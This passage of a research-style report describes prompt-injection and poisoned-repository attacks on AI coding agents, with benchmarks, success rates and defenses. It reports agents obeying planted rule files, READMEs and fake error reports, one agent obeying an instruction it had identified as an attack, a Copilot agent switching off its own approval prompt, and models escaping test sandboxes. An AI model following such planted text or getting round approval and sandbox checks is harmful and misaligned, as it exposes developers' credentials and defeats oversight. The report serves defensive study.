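The attacks' success depended heavily on how the attacker worded the instruction and little on what the developer typed. In a test with 20 of the attacks, two of the five wordings succeeded at most once each, and the other three succeeded 15 to 19 times each. In most failed runs, the editor executed either no commands or only ordinary ones. The researchers didn't record the models' reasoning, so it's unclear whether the models recognized these attacks or overlooked the instruction.

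Attackers benefit most when an agent can run commands without asking, and requiring approval would presumably have stopped some of the attacks. But approval prompts for commands don't cover the code an agent writes. In a separate test, the agent put the harmful action into one of the project's own program files in 277 of 314 runs (88.2%), where it would take effect the next time a developer ran the program.

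Maloyan and Namiot's survey misreports these results. It gives 84% as the success rate for stealing data and 41% as the rate for gaining lasting access to a computer, but those are the highest and lowest overall rates in the study. With Cursor's automatic setting, the success rate was 55.6% for stealing data, 62.7% for gaining lasting access, and 91.1% for attacks that only explored the system.

In May 2026, the same researchers published a follow-up, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It repeats the range of 41% to 84% without testing newer editors or models, so those figures still describe mid-2025. It also adds evidence that shared files are a realistic route for attackers. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 publicly shared skills and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. According to the follow-up, publishing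 a skill takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

### PackHallu: making an agent import a chosen package

PackHallu, an attack by Wang and colleagues, has a narrower goal than those in AIShellJack. The attacker wants the agent to write code that imports the attacker's package instead of a well-known one, such as the numerical library NumPy. The attacker's package works like the real one but also contains harmful code.

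The attacker doesn't know which model or harness the victim uses, what the victim will ask for, or what other files are in the project. The attacker can only share a poisoned rule file and publish the package. To find wording that works anyway, Wang and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites the planted text, tests each version on a stand-in agent, and keeps the most effective ones.

They measured success in two ways, because an import does no harm until the code runs:

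import rate = tasks in which the agent imports the attacker's package / tasks in which it would otherwise import the real one

run rate = tasks in which the attacker's package runs / tasks in which the code would otherwise run with the real one

The packages were harmless and came from a private registry. When the stand-in agent was the same as the victim, the import rate averaged 79.3% and the run rate 67.7% across five fairly small models in the OpenHands harness. The next table shows the results when the stand-in was OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B and was tested against a different victim. Each figure is an average over five packages.

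| Victim | Import rate | Run rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.6% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.1% |

So an attacker can prepare the text on a small, freely available model and use it against much stronger ones. Within OpenHands, more capable models were easier to attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those models following rule files more faithfully. If that's right, the same faithfulness that makes rule files useful also makes poisoned ones dangerous. Popular packages were harder to replace, perhaps because models have seen many examples of their correct use.

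Claude Code was the most resistant, but part of the reason was luck. Wang and colleagues examined its runs on 87 tasks that called for NumPy:

| What Claude Code did | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Used the attacker's package | 27 |
| Tried to import it, got an error because it wasn't installed, and went back to NumPy | 33 |
| Recognized the attack and refused | 16 |
| Used NumPy without mentioning the instruction | 11 |

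Claude Code started to follow the planted instruction in 60 of the 87 tasks (69%). More than half of those attempts failed only because it didn't install the missing package. In three of the 27 successful attacks, it identified the instruction as an attack and obeyed it anyway.

These tests mostly asked for a new, self-contained program rather than a change to an existing codebase. When the agent had to change several files in a real project, it imported the attacker's package in only 8 of 43 tasks (18.6%). Wang and colleagues think the surrounding code drew the model's attention away from the planted text. The rate may also have been lower because the existing files already imported the real package, which made the switch look out of place. Either way, the figures near 80% probably overstate the risk in a project like the order service.

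They also tested five programs that detect prompt injection, using 100 ordinary rule files and 100 poisoned copies.

| Detector | Poisoned files missed | Ordinary files flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

These programs can treat an instruction in a web page as suspicious, but rule files are harder to check because they normally contain little besides instructions. Even PIShield's false alarms would be a serious problem. In a batch of 1,000 shared rule files with one poisoned, PIShield would have a 79% chance of catching the poisoned file but would also flag about 110 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 140 would be real.

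### READMEs that pass off a script as routine

Text that ranks as tool output can still change what an agent does. READMEs explain how to use a project, so an agent that follows one is usually doing the right thing. The AI Now Institute exploited this in an attack called Friendly Fire, which targeted agents that were checking code for security flaws. The user only had to ask Claude Code or Codex to assess an outside library. According to The Hacker News (2026), the library's README presented a script as a routine security check. The agent took the script to be part of the job and ran it, which started the attacker's program.

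ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that the attack worked when the agent was in a mode where it approves its own commands. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attack is a proof of concept, which shows that it is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

The instruction hierarchy probably didn't help because the README didn't appear to conflict with the user's request. The user wanted a security test, and the README described something that looked like one. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it accepts certain settings files, but a README doesn't trigger that question.

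File names can carry instructions too. The code editor Windsurf had a flaw that added file names to the model's prompt. Liu and colleagues report that an attacker could put instructions in a file name to steal data without the user doing anything.

### Issues and error reports

When a developer asks an agent to fix an issue, the issue also describes the task, so the agent can't simply disregard the requests in it. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark from Concordia University with 696 malicious versions of six issues from two real projects. The headline result is a 79% success rate for attacks aimed at `AGENTS.md`. That file is an attractive target because a line the agent adds there at a stranger's request will load as an instruction in the next session.

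Security companies disclosed several attacks of this kind in 2026. In June, Tenet Security described one it calls agentjacking, which uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses Sentry contains a public key for sending those reports, and anyone can copy the key and use it to send a fake report. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the fake report looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with recent errors, the agent would read the attacker's text through a connection to Sentry and often carry out the "fix".

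The agent ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions, which gave that code access to cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports a success rate of 85% across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

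Tenet also counted 2,388 organizations with usable public keys. The attack works only if a developer has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it about errors, so this count isn't the number an attacker could have compromised. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* gives a firmer figure, reporting that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Muncaster's account mentions no attack by anyone other than Tenet. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet contacted it on June 3, but the filter can't solve the general problem because the agents would still treat other outside text as advice.

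The GitLost attack, which Noma Security disclosed in July, needed only a public issue. GitHub Agentic Workflows let an AI agent respond to events in a repository. In the workflow that Noma tested, the agent started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue and posted a reply. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the agent could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Text planted in the issue led the agent to copy a file from a private repository into its public reply.

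Who was at fault is debatable. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that the flaw had no fix in code and that GitHub hadn't yet documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* puts more weight on the workflow's excessive permissions and notes that GitHub's guidance already advised giving agents as little access as possible. The two accounts are compatible, because the model failed to treat the issue as information, but that failure would have exposed nothing private if the agent had been able to read only the public repository. Cross (2026) knew of no attack on a real organization as of September 2026 (*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*).

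Excessive access is also the problem in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for planning and building software. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in the service can lead an agent to access sensitive data using the developer's permissions. A developer may have access to dozens of projects, and an agent that uses those permissions can reach all of them while working on one.

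### False descriptions that contain no instruction

An attacker can also misdescribe the code. Suppose an outside contributor adds a function to the order service with a comment saying that it rejects negative totals, when it lets them through. An agent that trusts the comment might call the function and consider the developer's request finished. A misleading name could have the same effect, especially on an agent that works from search results or a repository map, where it may see the function's name without its code.

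The instruction hierarchy doesn't apply to such a comment, and a detector that looks for planted instructions should also miss it. Maloyan and Namiot put these attacks in a separate class of attacks that exploit how models understand code. The class includes cross-origin context poisoning, in which code from one source misleads a model about what to write elsewhere.

None of the success rates above measures this, so the evidence is indirect. Xu and Wu's agents mostly followed stale instruction files over the code, and some of Woolford and Suzuki's gave up a workable plan after a misleading summary. In both cases, agents acted on a false statement that they could have checked against the code. But those statements came from an instruction file or the agent's own earlier work, which carry some authority. Agents may be better at catching a false comment, because a comment has less authority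 and the code that disproves it is often on the next line.

Sapunov's generated codebases have neutral file names, so a researcher could use them to test the effect of misleading names directly. The researcher could give the same files accurate names in one version and misleading names in another, then count how many links agents get wrong in each.

Some false descriptions are much easier to check than others. Submitting an order with a total of −5 would show that the comment about negative totals is false. But suppose the comment said that this stage accepts negative totals on purpose because the payment service rejects them later. No test of the stage could disprove that, and the agent might not have access to the payment service. Developers do write comments like this, and these comments are often the only record of why the code looks wrong.

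The false description can also reach the reviewer who is supposed to catch the attack. In NVIDIA's demonstration, comments in the changed code influenced a second agent that summarizes changes for reviewers. A reviewer who read only that summary would have no reason to look for the five-minute delay.

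## Attacks through code that runs before or without being read

The attacks in the previous section worked because the model treated some text as true or followed it as an instruction. A project also contains code that runs as a side effect of ordinary work. Installing a project often runs its build scripts, running a single test can load a set-up file that all the tests share, and Git reads a settings file before running even a simple query. An attacker who can put a command in one of these files doesn't have to mislead the model, because the command runs when the agent does something that uses the file.

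Suppose the order service's tests share a set-up file that creates a fake database, and an outside contributor has added a line to it that sends the shop's passwords to a stranger's server. When the developer asks for the check on negative totals, the agent edits the right version of `check_amount.py` and runs the tests to confirm that the check works. Running the tests also runs the added line, which sends the passwords. The agent's beliefs about the stages were all correct, but it made the mistake of treating the set-up file as a tool to use and not as code it might need to inspect.

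Programmers make the same assumption all the time, since hardly anyone reads a library's installation script before running it. But an agent could read these files in seconds, which raises the questions of whether it does and whether reading them helps.

### Twenty poisoned repositories

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), a benchmark that measures this. They took 20 popular GitHub projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and planted code that reads a file on the computer and sends it to an outside server. The server was a fake one inside the test environment, and an attack succeeded if it received the file's contents.

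A real attacker could plant such code by getting a malicious change accepted or by taking over a contributor's account. The attacker in CIPR doesn't know what the user will ask for, so the researchers kept the harmful code the same and varied the user's side:

- **Task:** install and run the project, run its tests and make sure they pass, fix a reported bug, or add a requested feature.
- **Wording:** a plain request, a chatty and vague one, a very short and indirect one, or a vague one with typing errors.
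- **Guidance:** none, ordinary skills, or ordinary skills plus security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code.

They also placed the harmful code either directly in a file the task would involve or in a helper script elsewhere that the file calls. That makes 20 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,920 cases. Codex with GPT-5.4 attempted each case once, with permission to run any command without asking.

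GPT-4o then judged whether the agent had raised an alert by flagging the planted code, warning the user or refusing to run it. In a sample of 192 runs, GPT-4o and the human annotators each counted 20 alerts, though not always in the same runs.

| Task | Where the attack started | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and run the project | Build file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
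| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

A request to run the tests was the most dangerous, although it sounds like the most harmless of the four.

### Why agents rarely raised the alarm about tests

Zhu and colleagues think the agent's goal affects how it interprets a file. When they asked it to install axios, a JavaScript library, it examined the build file, noticed a suspicious command that would run during installation, and warned the user. When they asked it to run axios's tests, it treated a test file containing planted malicious code as part of the test setup. It then alternated between fixing failures and rerunning the tests, and never mentioned the planted code.

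That's plausible, but the two tasks also used different files. A command that runs during installation is a familiar warning sign, whereas test files often start servers and send requests for legitimate reasons. An agent might therefore be worse at spotting an attack in a test file, whatever the user has asked for.

The paper's percentages can be turned back into counts for the 641 runs without skills or rules, and these counts support that second explanation.

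| Task | Runs in which the agent read the poisoned file | Successful attacks in those runs | Successful attacks in the other runs | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the tests | 115 of 159 | 59 | 12 of 44 | 13 |
| Install and run the project | 140 of 162 | 37 | 11 of 22 | 50 |
| Fix a bug or add a feature | 281 of 320 | 26 | 0 of 39 | 4 |

In the runs on bugs and features, agents read the poisoned test file 88% of the time but raised only four alerts, so vigilance doesn't explain the attack's low success rate on those tasks. A more likely reason is that the agents ran fewer tests and often missed the poisoned ones. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that agents work more selectively when fixing an issue, so they are less likely to execute the poisoned file directly.

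In 23 of the 145 successful attacks, the agent never read the poisoned file, so even a better-trained or more suspicious model would have seen nothing suspicious. In the other 122, the agent read the file, but the counts don't show whether it did so before or after the harmful code ran. Reading the file first might not have been enough, because in half of the runs the file contained only a call to the helper script.

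### Security rules produced more warnings

Adding security rules to ordinary skills raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. Attack success fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, but that drop could easily be chance, and the rate was 22.6% with no skills or rules. Zhu and colleagues explain that the alert often comes too late, during or after the attack. If the tests have already sent passwords to an attacker, an alert is still useful because the user can change them, but it doesn't undo the leak.

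The averages hide a difference between tasks, though. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, with about 160 runs behind each figure:

| Task | No skills or rules | Ordinary skills | Skills and security rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 48.8% | 43.1% |
| Install and run the project | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| Add a feature | 11.9% | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 9.6% | 11.9% |

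The rules may have helped with installation, where agents already tended to examine the build file, but they did little for test runs, which most needed them. Attacks during bug fixes became more common as the researchers added guidance, perhaps because the skills led agents to run more of the tests. Zhu and colleagues didn't set out to test these differences separately, and some may be noise because the samples were small.

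### Vague requests and shallow work

The wording of the request mattered less than the task. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with plain requests, 26.5% with typing errors, 21.1% with chatty requests and 20.5% with very short ones. Only the reduction for very short requests was statistically significant after accounting for the task and the guidance (p = 0.036). That reduction may be overestimated, because the researchers chose these styles from a list of 15 after their attack rates stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark.

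Zhu and colleagues give two contradictory explanations for this reduction. In their main results, they suggest that an agent with too little information explores the project more thoroughly and so discovers the poisoned files. In their case study, they argue that such an agent does less work and stops before it reaches the harmful code.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. On a keyboard-firmware project, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after a plain request, compared with 37 calls and two test commands after a very short one. Across the runs without skills or rules, agents given short requests read the poisoned file about as often as agents given plain ones (82.5% and 83.9%) and raised slightly fewer alerts. If the agents given short requests had explored more thoroughly, they should have read the file more often and raised more alerts.

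So this isn't a good reason to write vague requests. The agent had fewer accidents because it did less.

Typing errors may work differently. In one Java project, an agent given a plain request found the planted code in the build file and removed it. Given a misspelled request, it read the same file, concluded that Java was missing, installed it and ran the build. This one case is weak evidence, because the overall effect of typing errors was too small to distinguish from chance.

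### Four combinations of agent and model

Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs without skills or rules on three other combinations of harness and model.

| Agent | Attack succeeded, all tasks | Attack succeeded, running tests | Alerts, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 44.7% | 10.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 41.9% | 12.8% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
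| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 12.2% | 8.5% |

Running the tests was the riskiest task for all four, though only by a small margin for OpenCode. The newer GPT model did no better than the older one in the same harness. GPT-5.4 was far safer in OpenCode than in Codex, but it also raised fewer alerts in OpenCode, so recognizing more attacks can't explain the difference.

Claude Code's low rate is hard to interpret. According to the paper, it completed no tasks in 610 runs, which is so unlikely that either the measure or the set-up was probably faulty. An agent that gets stuck early will also execute less poisoned code. The paper's task completion figures are generally unreliable. For Codex with GPT-5.4, one table gives 64.3% and another 36.8% for the same condition, so CIPR can't yet show how much useful work an agent gives up by being careful.

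### Git settings that ran a program at start-up

The agents in CIPR chose to run something, but in September 2026 Manifold Security disclosed flaws that could let an attacker's code run when a developer merely started an agent in a folder.

Many agents begin by running Git to find the user's current branch and changed files, the kind of information Claude Code includes in its opening context. To find changed files faster, Git can run a helper program named in a settings file inside the repository. Whoever prepared the folder could therefore make Git run any program. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that Manifold found eight such flaws in seven agents. The program ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

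Querying Git could execute code from the project, and in several agents it did so before the user had agreed to anything. The people who built these harnesses presumably thought of the query as just a way to look at the project.

| Agent | When the program ran | Status in early September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Before the user accepted the prompt about trusting the folder | Main flaw fixed by version 2.1.196, but a second, in its `ultrareview` command, still worked in 2.1.252 |
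| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Not fixed |
| Qwen Code | Before the user had logged in | Not fixed |
| Grok Build | At the first key press | Not fixed |
| goose | When the user ran its review command, before any call to a model | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |

Cursor had also released a fix. On the day Manifold published, OpenAI issued three advisories about the same kind of flaw in Codex and credited three unrelated research groups with finding it. Versions 0.131.0 and later of Codex's command-line tool are not affected.

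The attack works only if the project folder arrives as a copy, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive, because a normal Git clone doesn't include this settings file. Copying a folder is less common than cloning, but Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* points out that colleagues often share projects this way and that consultants use it to pass data to clients. Manifold advises anyone who receives a project as files to check its Git settings before starting an agent there.

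Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors had both fixed a similar bypass of their trust prompts years earlier. Anthropic had also fixed it once, in November 2025, when version 2.0.34 of Claude Code stopped running this Git query before the user accepted the trust prompt. Manifold found the old behavior again in a version from June 2026. Such a fix lasts only if every later change to the start-up sequence preserves that order, and users wouldn't notice if one didn't.

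Datadog Security Labs found that two coding agents could run an attacker's program after a developer agrees to trust a folder but before they type a request. In Codex, the project's settings for external tools started the program. In Claude Code, a project setting made the harness's background calls to Git run a program from the repository instead. Neither attack needed a response from the model. Trusting a folder can therefore let its programs start immediately, though a developer might reasonably think it only lets the agent read the files and suggest changes.

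### 0DIN's clean repository

Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding security flaws in generative AI, demonstrated an attack that would go undetected even if a developer scanned the repository before letting an agent install it. eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) dates the demonstration to June 25, 2026.

The attack starts with an ordinary request for Claude Code to clone a public repository and install its dependencies. One of the installed packages is designed to fail with a routine-looking error message that leads to another set-up step. According to Open Source For You, the attack exploits the agent's tendency to recover from errors by itself. Claude Code runs the extra step without waiting for permission, which starts a script that fetches a command from outside the repository and executes it.

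The malicious command was never in the repository. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*, this made it invisible to scanners, human reviewers and the agent. The agent took the error for an ordinary installation problem, and a developer who had checked the repository would have believed that it contained everything about to run. The repository did contain the script that fetched the command, and a careful reader could have asked why the script needed to run text from the internet. But many legitimate installation scripts also download things and run them.

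If the attack succeeds, the attacker controls the developer's account. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* lists access keys, documents, passwords and browser sessions among the things the attacker can reach.

This attack resembles those in the previous section, because the error message influences the model. 0DIN relied on the agent reading an error, finding the suggested remedy and trying it, which is also how an agent gets through most legitimate installations. Unlike with the Git flaws, there is no conventional bug that a new version could remove. Asking the user about every remedy would make the agent much less useful, and many users would probably approve this one. Like Friendly Fire, the demonstration is only a proof of concept.

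### Pinned plugins in Plugin4Shell

The third disclosure concerns people who had taken precautions. Coding agents can install plugins, which GitHub describes as packages that may contain skills, specialized agents and hooks. A plugin runs with the agent's access, which is usually the same as the developer's. Marketplaces, which list available plugins, therefore offer a safeguard called pinning. Somebody reviews one version of the plugin's code, and the marketplace records the 40-character commit hash that identifies that version. If the plugin's owner later publishes malicious code, the agent should still install the reviewed version.

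AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reported on September 17, 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the files they received were that version. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the pin would still look correct. With automatic updates on, the replacement could arrive without the user clicking anything.

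An attacker still needed control of a plugin that the victim had installed, which is a real obstacle but maybe not a high one. AIR says its earlier research on repository takeovers covered 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. The company sells a competing marketplace and advertises that its customers weren't exposed, so it has an interest in making the problem sound large. Its estimate of "millions of agents" counts those that could have been vulnerable, whether or not anyone attacked them.

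The flaw's location also limited who could fix it, because only the agent can compare the code it has received with the pin. A marketplace can reject plugins from hosts that permit the simplest form of the trick, but AIR says this wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, which had a different variant of the flaw.

Anthropic and OpenAI released fixed versions. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) lists Claude Code as safe from version 2.1.179 onward and Codex from 0.146.0 onward. As of September 21, GitHub Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI wasn't going to get one because Google had discontinued it. Users also had to track the separate flaws themselves. For example, Claude Code 2.1.193 checked its plugins correctly but still ran the program named in a folder's Git settings.

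## What limits the damage when the picture is wrong

Updating a harness fixes its known flaws, but it doesn't stop an agent from believing a false comment, following an outdated rule or editing the wrong `check_amount.py`. Some of these mistakes will keep happening because no agent reads everything. A team can remove some of the causes before a session, use a model that resists bad text, restrict what the agent can do, or catch mistakes afterwards.

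### Checking instruction files before a session

The simplest measure is to treat `AGENTS.md` as code, so that nobody, including an agent, can change it without another person's approval. A reviewer could then reject a line that an agent added at a stranger's request. Review wouldn't have caught the file planted in a Downloads folder or the one that NVIDIA's compromised library wrote, because neither was a proposed change to the project.

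Reviewers also look mainly at what has changed, so they can easily miss a line that has gone stale because nobody changed it. Automatically checking that every path exists would find some stale lines, but it would also raise many false alarms, as Ghimire and Damian's sample showed.

Checking rules is harder. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that turns the rules in an instruction file into programs:

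1. It splits the file by its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense by itself.
3. A model sorts the rules into four kinds, and a coding agent writes a check for each.

The examples below come from the instruction file for Visual Studio Code.

| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it |
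| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Never compile with `npm run compile` | Intercepts the command before it runs |
| Source | No unnecessary parentheses in arrow functions | Searches the syntax tree |
| Structure | Only certain subfolders may contain new files | Examines file paths and a graph of the imports |
| Design principle | Don't use another component's storage keys | Asks a language model, which can only warn |

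When a check fails, the agent learns which rule it broke and where, and can try again. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints when they used ContextCov, 67.0% when the rules were in the prompt, and 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work. ContextCov's feedback cost less than a third as much as the model's reviews, and Sharma reports no loss of working fixes.

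ContextCov enforces a rule whether or not the rule is right. In Xu and Wu's projects, it would have forced agents to follow the stale conventions. It would also enforce a malicious line that got past a reviewer. But it can limit its checks to changed code, which would suit the project that is removing MUI, since an agent could leave the old imports alone but couldn't add new ones.

### Inspecting a folder before trusting it

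Before starting an agent in an unfamiliar project, a developer can also check its instruction files, harness settings, installation scripts and, if the project arrived as a copy, its Git settings. This takes a few minutes for a small project but is impractical for a large one with hundreds of dependencies.

The harness's prompt asking whether to trust a folder is useful only if nothing has run before the developer answers. Manifold's Git flaws allowed code to run before then, and Liu and colleagues list similar flaws in several other products. Inspection also can't reveal a command that a script will download later, as in 0DIN's attack.

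### Ranking sources as a defense

Once text is in the context window, the first defense is the model's training. A model trained to follow an instruction hierarchy should not obey instructions planted in a comment. The hierarchy also helps the model keep following a team's rules when most of the code breaks them, as in a migration.

But the hierarchy doesn't account for who wrote a text or whether it is still true. A planted `AGENTS.md` gets the same rank as one the team has maintained for a year. If Wang and colleagues are right about why capable models were easier to attack, training a model to follow these files more closely could make the problem worse.

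Giving instruction files less authority than code is also a poor solution, because an outside contributor's code could then override the team's rules. A harness could help the model decide whether to trust an instruction file by reporting who last changed it and whether that change was reviewed. The model could then distinguish a file that appeared in Downloads an hour ago from one in the project's main branch.

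Researchers have also tried separating instructions from data more strictly. Maloyan and Namiot's survey reports that a training method called SecAlign lowered attack success from 96% to 2%, and that StruQ, which gives prompts and data separate channels, lowered it to below 2%. Defenses with results like these often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. The survey lists six detection systems with reported bypass rates below 12%, but adaptive attackers got past them 78–93% of the time. The survey misreports AIShellJack's results, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

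### Published rates for coding tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes unusually detailed figures for attacks in coding scenarios. They come from Shade, an attack program made by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Shade had therefore been trained on the test scenarios but not adapted to the newest models.

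In the same card, Anthropic introduced a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on. The probes are programs that inspect tool output for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Older Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
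| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

An average over attempts can hide a lot. With probes, the older Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. If every attempt had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would be

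1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

or about 39 scenarios out of 40. The actual number was 18, so Fable 5.1 held out completely in most scenarios and was weak in the others. Against the stronger Shade, it held out in only four, even with probes.

The Fable figures partly describe a different model. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects risky cybersecurity content, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger test, this happened for about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none was among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So a safeguard against misuse made the agent easier to hijack. But those 2,826 requests aren't a random sample, and the classifier may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier attacks.

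Earlier tests found much lower attack success rates. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. In June, Digital Applied (2026) quoted a success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5. By September, the same model's rate was 9.7% against the older Shade attacker and 86.9% against the stronger one. The switch to Opus 4.8, which answered 99% of Fable 5's requests in the older Shade test, may explain some of the increase from 0.41% to 9.7%. The increase from 9.7% to 86.9% shows how much a low rate can depend on the attacker.

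The figures in the table aren't for Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, which succeeded Fable 5.1 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in the table, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it describes its results on every prompt injection test as similar to Opus 5's or better, which could mean anything from no real change to a large improvement.

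These rates are hard to compare with OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic's Shade results cover only Claude models, and VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers. The closest to a shared test is another Gray Swan benchmark, built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several model developers. It uses 1,804 fixed attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, chosen because they worked on many models.

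Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and 0.3% in coding. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% overall, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The overall rates aren't coding rates because they include computer use, where Fable 5.1 did worst. The conditions also differed slightly, because Gray Swan tested Claude with Anthropic's blocking classifiers on and the other models through their public services.

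Even this benchmark has become harder. When Opus 5 came out, its rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate was 4.8% on the September version, which had new scenarios and attacks.

### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, even when the agent's picture of the code is wrong. The order service's tests use a fake database and don't need the internet, so the harness can run them with no network access. The line in the set-up file that sends the shop's passwords to a stranger's server will then fail, even though the agent didn't detect it. Keeping the passwords off that machine also prevents the line from sending them.

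The same restriction would have stopped CIPR's attacks, including those in which the agent never read the poisoned file. Security rules in the prompt made little difference to the number of successful attacks. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) discusses a database incident in which the agent could reach both the data and the backup, and makes the general point that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's abilities.

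A sandbox can block access that some work needs. Installing a package requires a connection to a registry, and fixing a payment bug might require a test account with the payment company. A team usually has to allow some hosts, and data can still leak through them. The GitLost leak went through GitHub itself, so blocking other websites wouldn't have stopped it, but narrower credentials would have.

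Sandboxes also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. Nine days earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed a similar escape in which its models exploited a previously unknown flaw. These were tests of hacking ability, so the models had far more reason to probe for weaknesses than an agent adding a check for negative totals. But the incidents show that sandboxes, like other software, can have bugs and incorrect settings.

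### Approval prompts

Many harnesses ask the developer for approval before running a command. This protects the developer only if they read the request and can judge whether to approve it.

There is little direct evidence about how carefully developers read approval prompts. Liu and colleagues call the prompts insufficient, but they base this on flaws that bypassed the prompts, not on a study of the people answering them. Still, developers may face too many prompts to read each one carefully. Claude Code took about 41 steps per task in tests by Gloaguen and colleagues. If a quarter of those steps needed approval, a developer with ten tasks a day would answer about 100 prompts, nearly all for harmless actions.

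Even reading approval prompts carefully might not be enough. In CIPR, the dangerous command was often the one that runs the tests. A developer who read the prompt closely would have approved that command, because the request called for it. The prompt shows the command but not the code it will run.

Harnesses reduce the number of approval prompts by listing commands that can run without approval, but these lists can have gaps. Liu and colleagues report that before version 2.3, Cursor didn't apply its list to commands built into the shell. In GitHub Copilot, planted text could lead the agent to change the approval setting, and the agent then no longer had to ask. Maloyan and Namiot report that Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by allowing only the user to change that setting.

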